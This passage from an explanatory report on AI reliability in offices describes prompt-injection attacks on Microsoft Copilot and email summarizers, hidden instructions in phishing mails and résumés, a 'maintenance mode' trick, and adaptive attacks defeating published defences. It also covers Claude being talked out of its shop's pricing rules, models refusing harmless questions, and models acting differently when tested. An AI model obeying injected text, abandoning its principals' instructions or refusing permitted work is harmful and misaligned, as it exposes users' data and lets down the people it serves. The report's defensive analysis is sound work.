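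In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another flaw of this kind, called SearchLeak. The Next Web reports that one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records a further such flaw, which Microsoft fixed in August.

On December 3, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more flaws, none of which needed a click. The team that found EchoLeak, now part of the security company Cato Networks, also found these. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against prompt injection blocked none of the three. Since EchoLeak, Copilot had gained new abilities, such as writing files and running code, each of which gave data another way to leak. Cato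 had reported all three flaws by August 20, and Microsoft fixed the last one 87 days later, on November 15. Cato again knew of no affected customers.

These were all demonstrations by researchers, so they show that theft was possible, not that it was common. Criminals have started to try simpler versions. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a campaign that the security company Barracuda found. The emails contained a malicious attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could make an AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. In another example, an invoice email instructed the assistant to include in its summary a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda also described a résumé with hidden text telling a screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. The company didn't say how widespread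 the campaign was or how often the instructions worked.

An attacker may be able to mislead an AI email summarizer without giving it any instructions. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) and *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026) describe an experiment by the security company Forcepoint. Its researchers wrote a fake email thread with no hidden text or commands to the AI, and ran 60 trials under six conditions. They found that false amounts and dates from the thread could end up in the summary. Such a summary accurately reflects the forged emails, but someone who reads only the summary won't see the odd address or clumsy phrasing that might have exposed the forgery.

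People can fool the five-label sorter too. Spammers have long padded their messages with innocent words to get past filters, and a customer could use legal vocabulary to get a letter sorted into the privacy category. The worst result is a wrong label, because the sorter can't send an email or open another customer's file. A general-purpose model that only receives one pasted letter and returns text can't do those things either, though it can still write a false summary. Whether someone can steal data through the model depends on what else the office has connected to it.

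### How well the defences work

Willison describes three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. The complaints office has to handle text from strangers, but it can let the summarising tool see only the letter in question and give it no way to send data out. Companies presumably buy tools that can search every mailbox because they are more convenient.

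Many products rely on filters that look for injected instructions. Even a very accurate filter can give poor protection against someone who keeps trying. If a filter catches 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 200 different emails has an 87% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^200). Ordinary tests miss this because they use a fixed set of known attacks.

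*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The researchers had more time and computing power than a typical fraudster. A fraudster also can't practise on the office's own system, but can buy the same commercial product to practise on.

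Newer models still have this problem. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, with attacks hidden in the material. PromptArmor, which sells security services, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark is designed to find attacks that work, so its results don't measure how often an office will encounter one.

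Separating instructions from outside material is more reliable. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called CaMeL. Suppose the clerk writes, "Email the delivery team the date in this letter." One model receives only this request and turns it into a short program that finds the date and sends it to the delivery team. A second model extracts the date from the letter but has no access to email or any other tool. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and checks that the office's rules allow the date to go to that recipient. A hostile sentence in the letter could make the second model return a wrong date, but it can't add a step to the program or change the recipient.

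In a standard set of tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for a system without this protection. That is a small loss for an office that handles private data. But the researchers acknowledge that CaMeL can't stop text in an email from making the summary of that email misleading, because the attack changes only what the summary says, not where the data goes. This attack matters most to a clerk who mainly wants summaries.

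Barracuda recommends combining several defences, including removing hidden text before the AI reads a message and requiring a person to approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. Approval helps most when the person checks the change with the supplier independently. If the approver relies on the AI's summary of the message, the attacker only has to manipulate the AI.

### Customers who steer a public assistant

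When a company puts a general-purpose system on its website, strangers write the prompts. The company's instructions might tell the assistant to answer questions about deliveries, but a customer can ask it to write an essay, reveal its instructions or agree to a refund. Barracuda's examples include a fake request to enter "maintenance mode", meant to make a support assistant disclose its configuration. As with an injected email, the model receives the company's instructions and the customer's messages in one sequence. But here it is supposed to follow some of the customer's requests, so it has to distinguish acceptable requests from unacceptable ones.

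Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows how persistent customers can persuade a system to act against its instructions. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through a messaging service. Its instructions were to make a profit, but employees talked it into handing out discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when staff were about 99% of the customers. The model agreed and announced an end to the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

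These customers were colleagues who probably enjoyed testing the shop, and newer models are likely to be harder to persuade. But members of the public do this for fun too. In 2023, a visitor to a California car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The dealer didn't honour the offer.

It is less clear when a company has to keep such promises. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had reasonably believed its chatbot's mistaken information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. Someone who manipulates a chatbot into selling a car for a dollar would probably have a much weaker claim. Between these extremes, a customer might push hard for a refund, be promised one and sincerely believe the promise. According to the Australian guidance, consumer law may apply to misleading outputs, so companies have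 a reason not to rely on the customer's bad faith as a defence.

An older support chatbot that chooses from 50 replies written by staff can't make a new promise, whatever a customer types. It may choose the wrong reply, and it will frustrate anyone whose problem the replies don't cover. A company can get part of this protection with a general-purpose system by restricting its outputs or by leaving decisions about money to ordinary software. For example, the assistant could propose refunds while a separate program rejects any above $20. This prevents any single large loss, but the company could still lose up to $10,000 if a trick spreads online and 500 people use it, so the program also needs a limit on the daily total.

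### Official guidance on unintended uses

In its guidance, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre describes general-purpose systems as supporting "an unlimited number" of planned and unplanned uses, and concludes that nobody can evaluate them all before deployment. One of its screening questions is whether people can easily adapt a system beyond its intended use through an interface that nobody tightly controls, which is true of almost any chatbot.

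The Centre advises organisations to write down the scope of each system, including its intended uses, foreseeable misuse, limitations and expected context. They should also make someone accountable for it, train staff, monitor compliance and tell people what will happen if they break the rules. Its example of a low-risk use is a chatbot that answers simple questions during business hours, when staff can monitor it. The risk grows if the chatbot answers more complex questions around the clock without supervision.

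This advice is sensible, but a list of foreseeable misuse will never be complete if the possible uses are unlimited. An office can partly avoid this problem by listing what it permits instead of what it forbids. It might allow staff to summarise, translate and draft, and require approval for anything else, especially if the output will affect someone's job, money or legal rights. A manager who wanted to use the system to rank clerks would then have to ask first, even though nobody had thought to prohibit it.

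Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that lawmakers regulate uses and their effects instead of the technical properties of models. A rule about hiring, for example, applies whether an employer ranks applicants with a purpose-built program or a chatbot.

Organisations don't always act on such principles. The Australian guidance cites a 2025 survey, the Responsible AI Index, in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about the ethical performance of AI but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place.

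## Why do errors get past the people who check the output?

Most offices rely on a person to read the output before anyone acts on it. Suppose the complaints office produces 1,000 summaries a month and 4% of them contain a serious error, such as a missing deadline. If reviewers catch 60% of these errors, they correct 24 of the 40 and miss 16. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce the 16 to about six, but only if the two reviewers tend to miss different errors. If both skim the summary without opening the letter, they will mostly miss the same ones.

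The 60% is invented for the example, and people in experiments often do worse.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence that it is wrong. It predates language models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to make decisions about defendants awaiting trial, with and without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make the decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened their racial disparity, because participants anchored on the number. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

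The same thing seems to happen with language models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 difficult questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. At least three people answered each question, and the researchers used the most common answer. On the questions that a Claude Sonnet model got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they could see three candidate answers from the model, each with a short reason.

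Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it), because people did better on the questions the model got right. An office that tracked only the average would miss that its reviewers had become much worse at correcting the model's mistakes. A different kind of help, in which a Gemini model split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers, had a similar effect.

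Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so they don't prove that the help caused the drop. The participants were paid online workers, who may have less reason to be careful than a clerk with a real customer. But the drop was large even though the researchers had tried to reduce automation bias by shuffling the candidate answers and hiding the model's confidence.

### Errors in fluent text

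A wrong date in a fluent summary is harder to notice than an obvious error like the translation that repeated one Italian word over and over. Careless writing by a colleague is often a sign of careless thinking, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong.

Programming is a good setting for studying this because researchers can plant errors and control whether they are visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew some Python six small tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

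Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they handed in defective code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager who asks a reviewer "are you sure?" may learn very little. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

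Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

People may be more careful after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. These numbers are small, and an overall comparison of silent defects before and after a visible failure showed no difference.

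Relins and Birks make a stronger claim, that the more persuasive fluent text is, the less reliable it may be. They cite a study of 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the training and prompts that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This is a good reason to distrust a model trained or prompted to persuade, but it is weak evidence about an ordinary summary of a letter.

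### The argument that checking repeats the work

Relins and Birks also argue that human review of general-purpose systems can't work as organisations expect. Their argument has five steps:

1. A person who oversees a narrow tool doesn't check its workings. The tool supplies a score of known accuracy, and the person adds context that the tool lacks and makes the decision.
2. A general-purpose system instead writes the analysis that the person would otherwise have written.
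3. To find an error in that analysis, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out independently.
4. A reviewer who already knows it didn't need the system, and one who works it out repeats the work that the system was supposed to save.
5. The organisation therefore can't have both the full time saving and the full safeguard.

The description of narrow tools seems too generous, since Green and Chen's participants had both a simple score and a case file and still relied on the score. This doesn't weaken the rest of the argument, but it suggests that human review was never as strong a safeguard as the comparison implies.

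A reviewer only sometimes has to know or work out the right analysis, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication, but finding those two factors takes longer. A clerk can confirm a quotation by searching for it in the letter, re-add a column of figures, or read a list of proposed corrections without rereading the whole report. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes a similar point about scientific papers, where a reader can check some things by skimming but others only by working through the argument's logic.

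An AI system can save time even when someone checks its output in full. A clerk who needs two minutes to read a letter and six to summarise it could instead read the letter and check a system's summary against it in three minutes. But if a case file takes ten hours to read and one hour to summarise, a full check still takes at least ten of the original 11 hours. The system therefore saves the smallest share of the time where most of the work is reading, which is also where people are most tempted to use a summary.

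### Cheap checks and expensive ones

In legal work, the effort needed to catch an error depends on the kind of error. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists what catches each kind of mistake in an AI-written brief. A free database lookup catches an invented case, but someone has to read a real case carefully to see that it doesn't support the point. If the brief has dropped a strong argument, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily.

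Omissions from a summary are also expensive to find, because the reviewer has to read the whole letter to know what is missing.

This affects which errors remain after a review. Suppose half of the office's 40 serious errors are unsupported additions and half are omissions. Reviewers who catch 90% of the additions and 30% of the omissions find 18 additions and six omissions, which is still 24 of the 40 errors, or 60%. But 14 of the 16 errors they miss are omissions. Anyone who reads the approved summaries and finds almost no invented facts could easily conclude that the review works well.

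Offices can save time by checking only some outputs, if they know which ones to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, reports that people must review all of a tool's output if it gives no indication of its confidence, because they have no basis for skipping any. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share they had to review to 49%, and errors stayed within the permitted limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool verify its own work cut the share to 44%, but this took 2.3 times as long and was the only approach that broke the error limit. The saving depends on confidence ratings that separate good outputs from bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models still do this poorly on open-ended tasks.

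Another shortcut is to check a few claims in each document. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model how much a reader learns when a document passes such a check. Their central measure is the predictive value of a pass, which in its simplest form is

P(sound | pass) = P(sound) / [P(sound) + P(flawed) × P(miss)],

where P(miss) is the probability that the check misses every error in a flawed document.

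Suppose 20% of an office's reports contain one false claim each and the rest contain none. A clerk checks five random claims in each report. If a report has 20 claims, the clerk will miss a false one 75% of the time, so a report that passes has a 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 84% chance of being sound. With 100 claims, this falls to 81%, barely above the 80% before checking. If each flawed 20-claim report had four false claims, the figure would be 93%. Random spot checks are therefore much more likely to catch a report with many errors than one with a single serious error. They work better when the clerk picks the claims that matter most, such as deadlines and amounts, instead of choosing at random.

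### The verification burden

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes what checking costs the person who does it in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article republished by the Kansas Press Association. The "verification burden", a term she links to a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems, is the time and mental energy that people spend deciding whether an output is accurate and suitable. Feigh divides it into three parts:

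- **Cognitive:** A writer generally knows when a draft is good enough. A checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or when to stop looking.
- **Time:** Finding an error leads to a correction, which someone then has to check. Research on AI suggestions has found that people are less likely to fix a mistake when the repair takes more work.
- **Motivation:** Writing produces visible progress, while an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong.

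The lack of motivation becomes more of a problem as systems improve. Feigh compares it to airport security, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones. Suppose a better model halves the error rate in the office's summaries from 4% to 2%. If reviewers catch only 20% of the errors instead of 60% because they now rarely find any, they will still miss 16 in every 1,000 summaries, as many as before. Real reviewers may not slacken that much, but the number of errors that reach customers won't necessarily fall as much as the model's error rate.

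A model's explanation of its answer may not help reviewers much either. Feigh cites a study in which an AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. Relins and Birks add that a model's stated reasons often don't reflect what determined its output, so finding them convincing is weak evidence that the output is correct.

The effect on productivity is unclear. In one randomised trial that Feigh cites, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. That trial used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's, and checking took up only part of the developers' time. Other research has found gains in office work. Feigh accepts that the evidence doesn't establish a universal verification "tax".

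### How many people check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time. The researchers work for Google, which sells AI products, and the Ad Council Research Institute. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure comes from the University of Melbourne's study with KPMG, which sells advice on AI.

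The two figures are compatible, because someone who checks nine outputs out of ten belongs in both groups. But neither survey measured how thoroughly people checked or how many errors they found, and respondents may overstate how careful they are.

Whether people check probably depends a lot on what their employer rewards. iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency* describes a study in the *Journal of Service Management* that ran six experiments with more than 1,300 participants and identified a lack of accountability for monitoring AI output as the root cause of "AI complacency". HKU's *The Verification Shift* (2026) warns that a reviewer whose employer mainly rewards speed will tend to approve everything. A clerk with a target of 60 summaries an hour has one minute for each, which is too little time to read most of the letters being summarized.

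Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, point to a longer-term risk. If expert reviewers get tired of this work and resign, their employers may replace them with junior staff, who are more willing to trust the output and sign it off quickly.

### Errors that reached clients and courts

In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to the Australian government on a computer system that helps enforce the conditions for welfare payments. The report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the government department stopped its publication. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte apologised, issued a corrected version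 and refunded part of the fee.

Rudge could spot the false reference immediately because he knew the field, which is consistent with Relins and Birks' argument. But anyone could have caught it by searching a library catalogue. Either nobody did this simple check or nobody acted on the result.

Courts have seen many more of these errors. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases ChatGPT made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, now keeps a database of court decisions that involve hallucinated material. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Even a senior British prosecutor recently cited a made-up case to the High Court, apparently after an internet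 search returned an AI-generated answer (*AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, 2026).

The number of recorded cases has been falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks or so of the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem given how many cases courts handle. His data support this for invented citations, although courts outside the United States are harder to search and some false citations must go unnoticed. The database is much less informative about real cases that briefs misdescribe, because a simple lookup won't reveal those errors.

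People sometimes fail to correct an error even after someone else has found it. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing didn't exist. In his correction, he removed the quotation marks but kept the wrong account of the cases. He led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 of its staff. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but the court didn't penalise the firm.

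Researchers make similar mistakes on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations were hallucinated in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Looking up a reference takes about a minute, but a paper may have 60, and each author, reviewer and editor can assume that someone else has checked them.

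### Workslop

When someone passes on AI output without checking it, the recipient has to check it instead. "Workslop" is AI content that looks professional but lacks the substance to be useful. The term comes from a 2025 survey of 1,150 American office workers by Stanford researchers and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers. Scott's *The Workslop Crisis*, a page from the business software company Workday, reports that about 40% of workers had received workslop and that each instance took around two hours to deal with. The researchers put the cost at about $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports that 40% of workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, 18% went from staff to their managers and 16% went from managers to their teams or further up.

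The survey put the cost at $186 a month for each affected worker, so if 41% of 10,000 employees are affected, the annual total is 4,100 × $186 × 12, or about $9.2 million. Both the $186 and the 41% depend on what people remembered and guessed. Respondents estimated their own lost time and judged whether a colleague had used AI, which they often couldn't know. Someone who receives a vague, padded memo may blame AI for what a colleague wrote unaided.

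The survey also gave no figure for how much time people lost to colleagues' bad work before they had AI, and the $9 million doesn't subtract any time that AI saved the senders. The survey is reasonable evidence that many workers feel they are cleaning up after other people's use of AI, but it doesn't show that a company of this size would be $9 million better off without AI.

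## Can reliability be established before a system is used?

People who check outputs miss many errors, so the complaints office would like to know how many errors to expect before it uses a system. It has the 93% figure for the five-label sorter, which comes from the letters that developers set aside. Nobody can give such a figure for a general-purpose system as a whole, but the office may be able to measure one for a particular prompt used on a particular kind of letter. Researchers disagree about how useful that figure would be.

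### Target, scope and reproducibility

Wang and colleagues argue that tests of task-specific systems have a clear target, a bounded scope and reproducible results, and that all three weaken when a system has no defined task.

The sorter can be tested directly on its job, which is to give the right label. A language model's accuracy at predicting tokens is a poor measure of whether it writes good summaries, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and hope that the results carry over to practical work. Wang and colleagues call the link between the two "often quite tenuous". *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles widely used to measure intelligence, with people's preferences between answers and with scores on practical tasks such as extracting information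 from text. Models that did better on the puzzles did not reliably do better on the practical tasks or in people's preferences.

A sample of old letters also covers the sorter's job reasonably well, but no sample can cover everything people might type into a general-purpose system.

Results are also harder to reproduce, because a general-purpose system's score depends on the prompt, any fine-tuning and the software around the model. A complaints office might well want a language model fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned models this way. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed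 similar.

Testing a model in isolation also leaves out the people and procedures around it, a mistake that Wang and colleagues call the "framing trap". They criticise S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for this mistake. The bill would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm, but much of that harm would depend on who used the model and how.

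This objection is strong against testing a model once for all purposes, but weaker against testing it for a single use. If the office decides that the system will summarise English complaint letters with a fixed prompt and a fixed model, the test again has a defined target and a mostly defined scope. Variation between runs still makes the score harder to reproduce, but the office can measure that variation by running each letter several times.

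### The lack of a standard for open-ended text

Relins and Birks think that naming the task isn't enough to establish reliability, because nobody has agreed what a correct summary is. Whether a text is fit for use depends on its accuracy, completeness, framing and relevance, and different readers need a different balance of these. Automatic checks can't establish that output is fit for use, even where they are easiest to build. They cite a 2025 study by Rein in which language models wrote computer programs that passed the prepared tests but were often unfit for use.

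Relins and Birks also argue that findings from one workplace carry over poorly to another. Matching two photographs of faces is much the same task in any police force, so a study of a face-matching system in one force is informative for the next. But summarising a document is a different task in a hospital, a court and a complaints office. General research can show that hallucinations occur, but not how often they will occur in a particular office's summaries or which ones will matter. Relins and Birks conclude that evidence has to be gathered for each deployment. They doubt that outside experts can make up for a lack of such evidence, since the experts would have no agreed criteria, methods or findings to apply.

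No universal standard for a good summary exists, but an office only needs one for its own purpose. It could require every summary of a customer's letter to include any deadline, every remedy the customer requests and any threat of legal action, and to contain nothing that the letter doesn't support. Two people could apply that list and mostly agree on whether a summary passes. A summary that passes could still mislead through its emphasis.

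Evidence from one setting also applies to others better than Relins and Birks suggest. Belem and colleagues found that models strengthened uncertain claims in scientific abstracts, news and radiology reports. An office can't assume it will see the same error rates, but it has good reason to test for the same error.

However, even specialists find it hard to write a good test. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. The models' measured accuracy improved significantly without those tasks. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 groups of questions after an audit for similar problems. If an office writes a test quickly, some of the apparent errors will probably come from the test itself.

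### What 300 trials without an error can show

Suppose the office checks summaries of 300 randomly chosen letters against its list, and every summary passes. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the system makes an error on each letter with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of 300 passes in a row is (1 − p)^300. With 95% confidence, the office can rule out any p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. For n letters, the limit is the value of p at which

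(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 letters and no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. If the office produces 1,000 summaries a month, up to about ten could still contain errors. A single error among the 300 letters would raise the limit to about 1.6%. To lower it to 0.1%, the office would need 3,000 letters without an error.

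The same rule applies to the five-label sorter, but what the 300 trials covered is easier to overestimate when output is open-ended. If one letter in 20 contains a deadline, only about 15 of the 300 tested whether the system includes deadlines. Fifteen successes in 15 trials are compatible with a system that omits as many as 18% of deadlines. To get that limit down to 1%, the office would need 300 letters with deadlines.

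The office also can't reach 300 by running 30 letters ten times each, because a model may fail on a difficult letter every time. Repeated runs measure how much the output varies for the same letter, but the office needs new letters to measure how well the system handles the range of complaints. The limit applies only to errors that the checkers notice. If they catch 60% of errors, 300 apparent passes put the limit on the true error rate at about 1.7%, not 1%.

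The result holds only for the prompt, model version and kind of letter in the test. It also depends on settings that a clerk may never see. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right for 92.4% of the groups of questions when it was allowed to reason at length, but for only 74.3% when the reasoning effort was set to low. A provider that changes the default effort, as Anthropic has done, can therefore make an office's test out of date without changing the model.

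Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and can behave differently in the two. They are mainly concerned with tests for dangerous abilities. An office can reduce the problem by testing with real letters and the prompt that clerks will use.

### Foreseeing which tasks will fail

No office can test every request in this way, so people also have to judge which tasks a system will probably handle. Bengio and colleagues call the capabilities of general-purpose systems "jagged". In early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled with some simpler things, such as recovering from basic errors in a long task. Accuracy on a mathematics problem could also fall significantly when it included irrelevant information, which customers' letters often contain.

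For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected nearly 19,000 examples of people using the answer to one question to predict the answer to another. When mistakes were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their successes encouraged people to trust them where they would fail. The models are old, but the problem may persist in better ones because people will have more successes to generalise from.

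Human judgement is a poor guide, and Kelly and colleagues' data suggest this is because questions that are easier for people are not always easier for models. Four people attempted the original question in each group of questions, and the researchers kept only groups where at least three of them got it right. The models averaged 89% on questions that all four people had solved and 93% on questions that one person had got wrong.

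An average score can't show whether failures are foreseeable. Two systems could each complete 90 of 100 tasks, with one failing on the ten hardest and the other on ten at random. An office could work safely with the first by giving the hard tasks to staff. Dhar and colleagues therefore recommend plotting a system's success rate against task difficulty, and treating a clean drop at the hard end as a sign of predictable behaviour. The plot needs a scale of difficulty that suits the system, and Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that how hard people find a task is not a suitable scale.

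### Current measurements

In Kelly and colleagues' test, requiring models to answer correctly 16 times instead of once cut the five best models' average to 86%. The stricter requirement also widened the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when 16 correct answers were required, partly because it refused to answer a few harmless questions.

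Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, measures how often they guess. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and allows the model to decline. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model couldn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer anyway. It published the rates below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). All four models also took Kelly and colleagues' test:

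| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct | Guessed when it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 76.6% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 50% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent of the four models, but it also guessed the most. Consistency matters more to an office that asks only about the letter in front of it, while guessing matters more to one that relies on the model's memory of consumer law.

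The guessing rate doesn't show how many wrong answers a user will get, because it leaves out how many questions the model can answer correctly. A model that can answer 90 questions out of 100 and guesses at half of the rest gives five wrong answers, while one that can answer 40 and guesses at 11% of the rest gives about seven. A low rate is still valuable, because a clerk can look up the answer to a question the model left unanswered but may not notice a wrong answer.

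### The case for testing each use

Despite these difficulties, reliability may be measurable enough for the office, which only needs to know whether a system is good enough for one job. If a clerk takes three minutes to read a letter and check its summary, the 300-letter test takes 15 hours. That is a reasonable amount of time for an office that will produce 1,000 summaries a month, but not for a clerk who has a new kind of request every day.

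The office should also compare the system with its staff, who make mistakes too. On the original questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on single tries. The people worked without calculators or other tools, and nobody tested whether they would be right 16 times in a row. But few offices have measured their clerks' error rates, and an office that demands near-perfect software may be setting a standard its existing process would fail.

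Dhar and colleagues are more optimistic still, arguing that tests on many tasks support predictions about new ones. A standard statistical guarantee limits the gap between measured and true performance, and that limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples. They extend this to several tasks and conclude that testing on n tasks tightens the guarantee by a factor of about √n, so testing on nine tasks instead of one would make it about three times as tight. The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the tested ones, and it applies to the average across tasks, so a model that averages 95% on 20 office tasks could still do badly on the next one.

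Models are also improving quickly. Under Kelly and colleagues' strict rule, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra 92.4%. All four models came out between late July and late November 2026.

Rabanser and colleagues seem to contradict this, finding only small gains in reliability over 24 months of model releases. Gains were moderate on customer-service tasks and almost absent on general assistant tasks. But they designed their measures to be separate from accuracy, so their consistency score, unlike Kelly and colleagues' strict score, doesn't rise when an agent goes from always failing a task to always completing it. The newest models they tested also date from mid-2026. Both results could therefore be right. Users may see fewer failures but find the remaining ones about as hard to predict.

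Rabanser and colleagues also caution against assuming that more capable models will be reliable. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers design harder tests as models improve. Employers may similarly give better models harder work.

Test results also go out of date sooner when models improve quickly. An office that moves to a better model probably gets fewer errors, but it has to spend another 15 hours testing to be sure.

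Bengio and colleagues report that systems have generally become more reliable and hallucinate less often, but that no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical domains need. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before a system moves from a contained trial to ordinary use, much as aircraft must pass certification. The minimum should be higher where nobody reviews the output, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working alone.

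### Regulating uses or pausing deployment

Wang and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate how AI is used. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties, such as the amount of computation used to train it, only as a last resort. They would require that rules about use be impractical, that the technology itself pose a severe and plausible risk, and that the technical rule do more good than harm.

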